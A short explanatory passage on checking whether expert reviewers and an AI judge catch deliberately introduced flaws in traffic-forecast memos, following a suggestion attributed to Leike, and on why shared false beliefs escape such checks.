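The council should also check that the experts notice serious flaws. Leike suggests deliberately damaging an answer, because the damaged version is very probably worse than the original, even if nobody knows how good the original was. The council could take 50 memos, change each forecast so that it counts weekend traffic twice, and see how often the judge and the experts prefer the original. Leike cautions that the choice of flaws matters and that natural ones are hard to make.

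Damaged memos can reveal carelessness but not a false belief that everyone shares. If the experts and the judge all wrongly think that road charges ruin shops, they will approve the same mistaken memos and the gap will stay near zero, no matter how many memos the experts read. Sales records from cities that already charge drivers could expose the mistake, because neither the experts nor the models produce them.
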